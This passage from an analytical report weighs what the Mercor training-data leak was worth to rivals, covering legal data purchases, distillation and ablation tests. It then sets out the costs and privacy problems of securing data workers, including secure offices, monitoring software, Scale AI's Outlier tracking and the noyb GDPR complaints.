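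| Test questions | Anyone who wants a higher score | When the owner replaces the test | Public benchmarks |
| Unreleased outputs | Rivals and reporters | When the model comes out | The released model, within its terms |
| Product plans | Rivals and investors | At launch | Job advertisements and interviews |
| System names | Intruders | When the owner closes the route | None |
| Workers' personal data | Impersonators | Hardly ever | None |

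Leaked guidelines would show a rival how another developer handles difficult cases, but the rival would still have to train its model to do the same. Attackers might get more from safety guidelines like those Surge AI left publicly accessible, which show the limits a model was meant to have. The model's actual limits may differ, and the developer can change them after a leak.

A rival could judge roughly how good an unreleased model is from a few of its answers. A thousand answers with the reasoning written out could be enough to train on, judging by Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment. The answers would lose most of their value once the model was released and anyone could pay to query it.

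Developers' departures from Scale AI suggest that they care about keeping their plans secret, and Barber and Denain list confidential training priorities among the reasons for moving data work in-house. But a rival that learns of a plan still has to carry it out, so the leak mainly saves the time the rival would have spent finding out what to work on. That could be months if the rival learns that a competitor has already tried something and given up.

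A system's name is almost worthless by itself. In the Claude Mythos case, the group also needed a contractor's access. Workers' personal data keeps its value for much longer. TBPN Digest warns that interview videos linked to a person's identity make convincing deepfakes possible. An impersonator could use one to fool the worker's bank or another vendor that interviews applicants on camera. None of the estimates of what the leak was worth to China includes this harm to workers.

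### Buying the same kind of data legally

American vendors are allowed to sell training data to Chinese developers. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) contrasts this with the strict export controls on chips. The Justice Department already restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data, and Dagher proposes a similar rule for custom training data, including reasoning that experts have written out.

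The six biggest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, so it is third-hand. Z Finance puts China's whole budget for high-end data at no more than 2 billion yuan, roughly $280 million. Both figures could be right only if much of the $500 million pays for simpler work.

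The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Chinese developers supplied about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June, so those developers would have paid it up to about $10 million that quarter, ten times what the thieves wanted for everything they had stolen. Osawa reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027.

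Kourabi and Patel believe tasks bought from Surge AI "played a huge part" in improving two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Zhipu's GLM-4.6. They offer no comparison with versions trained without those tasks, so this is an informed opinion. If they are right, this supports Tan's view that such data is valuable but weakens the claim that the leak gave China something new.

A Chinese developer that can legally buy ordinary tasks, with technical support, has little reason to pay thieves for them. It can't buy exclusive work that Mercor did for its American rivals, so that part of the leak has no direct legal substitute. If the United States adopted Dagher's rule, stolen copies of ordinary tasks would also become more attractive.

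### Training on a leading model's answers

A rival can also bypass the vendors through distillation. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June 2026 of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all raised the problem in February, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. These are the developers' own allegations, but they are better evidence of copying than anything public about the Mercor files. In July, China's commerce ministry said in turn that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

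Interconnect, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that some Chinese developers distill because China lacks a full data industry to supply them. That industry is growing. Huxiu reports that UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was in talks in September at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

Much distillation is legal. War on the Rocks describes it as a standard method that every developer uses, including on its own models. For Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview*, researchers had one of Alibaba's open models attempt 51,000 programming tasks and published 258,000 records of its attempts. Another open model, trained on these records, solved 59.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Even at $200 each, 51,000 tasks would cost more than $10 million, but these are free to download.

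People disagree about how much distillation contributes to a model's performance. Lawfare quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as saying that the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 can't be "explained away by distillation". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks its effect is overstated. Ball's view deserves extra weight because OpenAI has complained to Congress about distillation. Kimi K3's Claude-like style doesn't contradict his view, because a model can pick up another's style without acquiring its abilities.

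Distillation can't fully replace what a leak might provide. A model's answers show what it can already do, so a rival that relies on them will tend to stay behind. A leak might include stumpers, which are tasks the leading model failed. A rival that was far behind couldn't do much with them, but one that had nearly caught up would struggle to find anything similar elsewhere.

### What would settle the dispute

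There is no public evidence that anyone trained on the Mercor files, but this only modestly supports the low estimate, because a developer that had done so would keep quiet about it. Any evidence might have to come from the developer's models. If a rival's model could correctly fill in the made-up numbers in a forecast for a company that Mercor's contractors had invented, its developer had probably trained on the files, unless Mercor had sold it the same material. A model that scored well on Mercor's exposed tests but poorly on new tasks of the same kind would be weaker evidence, since its developer could have bought similar tasks.

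Even proof that a developer had used the leaked files wouldn't show how much they had helped. Data buyers can measure this through ablation, which means training a model with and without a particular dataset and comparing the results. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers now do this and blacklist vendors that sell them bad data.

A developer whose files leaked could run the same experiment on its own copies. It would take an open model that a rival might start from and train two versions, one on tasks from the open market and the other on those tasks plus the leaked material, then test both on new tasks. If the second version did no better, the leak probably gave rivals little they couldn't buy. If it did much better, the developer could work out how many more purchased tasks would produce the same improvement. The price of those tasks plus the cost of the extra computing would be a reasonable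 estimate of the leak's value. The tasks behind Mercor's 11-point gain would be worth at most about $3.9 million by this method, at normal prices. To be worth billions, the leak would have to contain hundreds of times as much useful material, or something that no amount of purchased tasks could match. No developer has published such an experiment.

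## What it costs to keep feedback work secret

Nobody has a good estimate of what a leak costs, so developers have to guess how much to spend on preventing one. They can bring data workers into guarded offices, give them locked-down computers, hire them directly, use fewer of them, or monitor what they do on their own computers. Each measure makes some leaks harder, but none can stop a worker from telling a friend what she read.

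### Secure offices

Sama banned personal devices at its secure office in Nairobi, so the people who labeled footage from Meta's glasses had no phone to photograph the screen. An office also makes it hard for workers to rent out their accounts, because a supervisor can see who is sitting at the desk. According to Digital Watch's *Human workers behind AI training raise new privacy concerns*, the workers had also signed strict confidentiality agreements. These measures didn't stop some of them from describing the footage to reporters.

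Offices are slow to open and fill, whereas people working from home can start the same evening. One of Mercor's projects for Meta had around 5,000 people in its Slack workspace. If each office had 200 desks and ran two shifts, the vendor would need 13 offices to seat them all.

Secrecy is harder to maintain when the work covers many languages. In 2019 about a dozen people reviewed Google's Dutch recordings. A developer that wanted a dozen reviewers in each of 40 languages would need only 480 people, but they would live in dozens of countries. It could open many small sites, or hire speakers of each language who already live near one large site. The second option is cheaper, but someone who left their home country 15 years ago may not know its current slang.

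Requiring people to work in an office also excludes those who can only work from home. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability. One rater on Google projects had left a job on a campus after catching COVID three times, with worse lasting symptoms each time.

### Managed computers and direct hiring

A developer or vendor can instead send each worker a computer that it controls. The company can then block screenshots, USB sticks and outside chatbots, and cut off access when the project ends. But someone has to set the restrictions properly. Thomas Le Bonniec had no trouble taking screenshots at the Siri office in Cork. Even with the right settings, a worker at home can still photograph the screen with a phone.

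The equipment is expensive for short projects. If a laptop costs $800 with delivery and the vendor doesn't reuse it, it adds $2 an hour to a 400-hour job and $20 an hour to a 40-hour job. The vendor could avoid buying the laptop by streaming the work from its own servers to the worker's own computer, but that needs a fast, reliable connection, which rules out some regions.

Hiring data workers directly avoids the risk that a vendor will leave Google Docs open or expose a database that holds several rivals' projects. Apple did this with Siri reviews after 2019. But developers also leave files open by mistake, and xAI's tutors talked to reporters even though the company employed them directly.

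The main cost of hiring annotators directly is idle time. A vendor can drop its chemists when a project ends, but a developer that employs chemists and needs them for only half the year pays twice as much for each useful hour. Direct hiring therefore suits steady work in a few languages better than a sudden need for 300 chemists.

### Smaller, better-paid teams

A smaller team has fewer people who can leak the guidelines, but it takes longer to finish the work. If a project needs 200,000 hours of work and everyone works 20 hours a week, a team of 10,000 finishes in a week, while a team of 500 needs 20 weeks. By then, the developer may have replaced the model they were rating. Paying workers $3 an hour more would add $600,000 to the project's cost, and nobody knows whether it would make them less likely to leak.

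A small team also covers fewer languages and ways of life. This hardly matters for checking a proof, but it matters a lot for judging whether a joke is offensive in both Lagos and Manila.

| Method | Makes harder | Doesn't stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure office | Phone photographs, rented accounts, use of outside chatbots | Conversations | Slow to expand; few regions and languages |
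| Managed computer | Copying files, screenshots, pasting into chatbots | Phone photographs, conversations | Equipment and delivery |
| Direct hiring | Vendors' mistakes and break-ins at vendors | The developer's own mistakes, conversations | Pay for idle time; slow to recruit |
| Smaller, better-paid team | Leaks of the guidelines | One careless or angry member | Higher wages, slower work, fewer languages |
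| Monitoring software | Pasting into chatbots, false hours | Phone photographs, conversations | Workers' privacy; another store of secrets |

### One precaution at three pay rates

How much a precaution adds to the cost depends on what the worker earns. Sama's labelers took home at most about $2 an hour on the toxic text project for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022. That figure is old, but pay in poorer countries still seems very low. An AFP investigation, reproduced in Casilli's *New Report by AFP*, found that training AI generally pays "just a few dollars". The Dutch research group SOMO cites labelers in the Philippines who said in 2025 that Scale AI paid them less than the legal minimum. American generalists in the union survey earned a median of $15 an hour, and the former bankers who worked for OpenAI earned $150.

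Suppose a project takes 10,000 hours. One precaution, such as a secure desk, adds $3 an hour. Another, such as repeated identity checks, has no direct cost but takes up paid time, so the work takes 5% longer. The $3 and the 5% are assumptions.

| | Kenyan labeler | US generalist | Former banker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $2 | $15 | $150 |
| Pay for the project | $20,000 | $150,000 | $1,500,000 |
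| With $3 an hour for a secure desk | $50,000 (+150%) | $180,000 (+20%) | $1,530,000 (+2%) |
| With 5% more working time | $21,000 | $157,500 | $1,575,000 |

The desk more than doubles the Kenyan labeler's cost but barely changes the banker's. The identity checks cost $1,000 for the labeler and $75,000 for the banker. A developer concerned only with money should therefore spend freely on equipment for experts and avoid wasting their time. But a banker who does this work in the evenings may refuse to travel to an office at any price the developer is willing to pay.

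The developer also pays more per hour than the worker earns. OpenAI's contract price with Sama was $12.50 an hour, so an extra $3 an hour would have raised OpenAI's bill by 24%, rather than the 150% calculated from wages.

The same figures show what it would cost to move work for the sake of secrecy. Giving the Kenyan labelers' 10,000 hours to American generalists would add $130,000 in pay. If that cut the chance of a serious leak by five percentage points, it would pay for itself only if the leak would cost the developer more than:

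$130,000 ÷ 0.05 = $2.6 million

The move might not reduce the chance at all. There is no evidence that Americans leak less than Kenyans.

### Pay and insecurity among American data workers

The $15 median comes from the study by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents were paid for a median of 29 hours a week, which at $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 22% said they had been homeless at some point because they couldn't afford housing.

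Unpaid time makes the real rate lower. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they received pay for such time. Someone who earns $15 for each of 29 hours and waits another eight without pay makes:

29 × $15 ÷ 37 ≈ $11.76 an hour

The work was also insecure. Vendors had suspended 31% of the respondents at some point, and 88% of those got no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost three months of work over an unspecified breach of the community guidelines. Support sent what looked like an automated reply, and the worker got the account back only because a manager who knew them intervened.

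These figures probably describe dissatisfied workers better than data workers as a whole. The researchers tested the survey on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, where people with complaints were more likely to see it and answer. Most respondents who named an employer worked for vendors such as Telus and GlobalLogic, so the results are weak evidence about Mercor's lawyers. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points on the suspension figure.

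The study didn't cover leaking, and no one else has good evidence that low pay or sudden dismissal makes workers leak. The link is plausible, since a worker who has just lost her account has less to lose by talking. But job insecurity can also keep people quiet. A rater in Texas with post-traumatic stress disorder said the worst part was having to "stay silent and not complain", because the company could end the job at any moment.

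Some respondents revealed things that a vendor would consider confidential. A rater for a GlobalLogic subcontractor described a model that recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. The rater said the advice was completely false and worried that patients might delay treatment. These disclosures don't show that bad conditions cause leaks, because the researchers heard only from people willing to talk.

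A vendor could find better evidence by using its own records to compare known leaks from similar projects before and after a pay cut, or from projects that ended with and without notice. No vendor has published such a comparison.

### How monitoring spread

Early crowdwork sites paid by the task, so they had little reason to care what else workers did. Vendors that pay people by the hour to work at home have a reason to check their hours, and the software that does this can also look for leaks. Katya found that installing it had become part of starting a job at Mercor. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* mentions AI proctoring and software that captured workers' screens. Workers could evade the monitoring by switching off the software, as the retail expert did.

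xAI introduced monitoring for people it employed itself. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that the company had told tutors to install Hubstaff, a program that tracks working time and the websites and applications a person uses. Some would have had to put it on their personal computers. Tutors objected, and after the reporters asked about the policy, xAI let those who had requested a company computer wait for it. That was a sensible compromise, because a program on a work computer is much less likely to record a worker's bank account or messages from her doctor.

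Scale AI has published unusually detailed rules for monitoring on its Outlier platform. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarizes a notice dated August 19, 2026. On monitored projects, the software captures the screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. These captures may include other tabs, notifications and information about third parties. An automated warning can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture.

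One capture a minute is enough to catch a habit but will often miss a single act. If a worker has an outside chatbot open for 20 seconds, and the captures come at random moments, there is about a one in three chance that one of them shows it. If she does this ten times, the chance that at least one capture shows the chatbot is:

1 − (2/3)^10 ≈ 98%

Screen captures cannot show a worker photographing the screen with a phone. Monitoring is therefore more likely to catch workers who are in a hurry than anyone who has planned a leak.

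### The case for monitoring

Scale AI told Reuters that its checks prevent fraud, keep clients' information confidential and make sure people receive the right pay. The case for these checks is stronger than this summary suggests.

Some of these workers read private conversations. When a ChatGPT user describes her divorce, the vendor can choose who reviews the conversation and check what that person does with it, but she can't. If the vendor lets the reviewer read her messages on a home computer and keeps no record of what happens to them, it protects the reviewer's privacy by putting hers at risk.

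Because some accounts are rented out, a vendor can't rely on the person who signed the NDA being the one who reads the confidential material. Repeated face checks are unpleasant, but they address this problem. A simpler check, such as a code sent by text message, wouldn't, because the account's owner can pass on the code.

Records also matter when another safeguard fails. Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on its feedback platforms for months, and the company could later look for misuse only because it still had what contractors had typed.

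One person's leak can also cost many honest workers their income. Monitoring might prevent some of these losses and can clear a worker whom a client wrongly accuses. Above all, it lets people work from home. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive* quotes Scale AI as emphasizing that contributors "choose when and how much they work". If vendors couldn't monitor home workers, clients might insist on secure offices, which would exclude many disabled people and parents of small children, as well as whole countries.

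This is a convincing case for keeping logs of sensitive work and for some repeated identity checks. It is a weaker case for capturing everything on a personal screen, because Anthropic's evidence came from its own platform and not from contractors' home computers. In 2024, workers at the vendor Accenture who write Google's help pages negotiated a union contract that bans software for monitoring keystrokes and mouse movements. Their work may be less secret than rating an unreleased model, so this doesn't prove that every project could do without such software.

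### The French report and the complaints against Outlier

On October 15, 2026, the research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works published *Surveillance at scale*, a report on Outlier's European workers. It draws on 35 interviews and an analysis of the platform's software. Ciraolo (2026), in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, reports that most interviewees had degrees and that they earned about €1,200 a month on average, 30% below the cost of living. They recalled advertisements promising up to $30 or $40 an hour. Workers usually had around 20 minutes to finish a task and got half the pay if they missed the deadline.

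The researchers identified 16 tools that Outlier used to track workers and that sent data to outside companies, including social networks and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Interviewees often had to share biometric data too, according to *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata* (Nag, 2026). Thirty-five interviews can't establish how common low pay is among the platform's more than 900,000 workers, but anyone with an account can check the technical findings by looking at what the website sends.

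On October 27 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with data protection authorities, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) names DiPLab, Reversing.Works and the French legal group Intérêt à Agir as partners. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company with a main office in the European Union normally deals with one lead regulator. Scale AI has no such office, so each worker complained in their own country, and the regulators could reach different decisions.

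The complaints make three accusations:

- Outlier puts trackers on workers' devices that send data to companies including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook.
- Workers have to send identity documents and videos of their faces to a verification firm, Persona, again and again without explanation.
- Scale AI did not answer workers who asked for copies of their data.

Up to 19 trackers monitor a worker, and some record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of the whole work session. The report's figure of 16 tools may differ from the 19 trackers only because they were counted differently.

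Thomas Le Bonniec, who now does research at DiPLab, said that such surveillance would be unacceptable in any other job in the European Union. That is too strong, since banks there have to record traders' calls, though they don't normally share information about those calls with TikTok. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Scale AI's clients should be asking the same question. It is inconsistent for a company to withhold a client's name from its own workers but let outside trackers collect details of the pages they work on.

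Scale AI rejected the claims as unfounded and inaccurate. It said that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, and that contributors turn on the screen recording themselves. It also said that it does not sell their personal data or use it to train customers' models. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

Scale AI's own notice complicates the consent argument. Popular AI points out that the company's legal basis for screen monitoring under the GDPR is "legitimate interest", not consent, meaning it says it needs the data for a proper purpose and that workers' rights don't outweigh this need. Workers can refuse monitoring and keep their accounts, but they can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

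Keeping a client's material secret is a proper purpose, so the screen captures may well survive a legal challenge if Scale AI limits them carefully. The advertising trackers are much harder to defend because they don't protect the client, and European law generally requires consent before a company puts them on someone's device. The face checks are easier to defend than the trackers because they serve a real purpose, but the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data that identifies a person, and a legitimate interest alone isn't enough. Scale AI would probably need workers' explicit consent, and a regulator may doubt that they give it freely when they would lose the job by refusing.

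The EU's Platform Work Directive also bars platforms from using automated monitoring to collect data while a person isn't working or offering to work, or to process private conversations. A screen capture that happens to include a message from a worker's sister could be a problem under that rule, even if the worker was on a paid task when the message arrived.

### Screenshots and faces become a new target

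Monitoring creates copies of the very things it is meant to protect. Suppose 10,000 people work 20 hours a week on monitored projects, and the software takes one capture a minute:

10,000 × 20 × 60 = 12 million images a week

If each task takes 20 minutes, every task appears in about 20 images. An intruder who copied a week of captures would have nearly everything the 10,000 workers saw that week, including any guidelines they had open. Even if the developer had split the project so that nobody could see the whole, the captures would hold the parts in one place.

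Lawsuits over the Mercor breach describe stolen screenshots as well as images of faces and identity documents. Screenshots can also harm people who never worked for the vendor, such as a friend whose message was on a worker's screen.

Deleting images quickly greatly reduces how many an intruder can steal at once. Scale AI says it deletes ordinary captures after seven days, unless it selects them for an investigation, and keeps screen video for up to 90 days. On the imaginary project, a seven-day limit leaves 12 million images to steal at any time, compared with 624 million if the vendor kept them for a year. The limit helps less against an intruder who goes unnoticed for a month and copies each week's images before the vendor deletes them.

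Scale AI's policy lets it keep identity verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact with the platform. If a vendor has a steady workforce of 100,000 and people stay for a year on average, 100,000 leave every year. A vendor that kept records for the full two years would hold them on 200,000 former workers as well as the 100,000 current ones. Two thirds of the people whose face data could be stolen would no longer be earning anything from the company.

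A vendor could delete the face video once it had checked the face against the identity document, and keep only a record that the worker had passed. But it would then be harder to notice the same face appearing later with another person's documents, which could reveal one person posing as several. The Platform Work Directive restricts that kind of search anyway. It forbids platforms from identifying a worker by comparing the worker's face with a database of other people's faces, though they may still check it against the worker's own documents. The directive may therefore protect European workers' faces better but make it harder for developers to guard against rented accounts.
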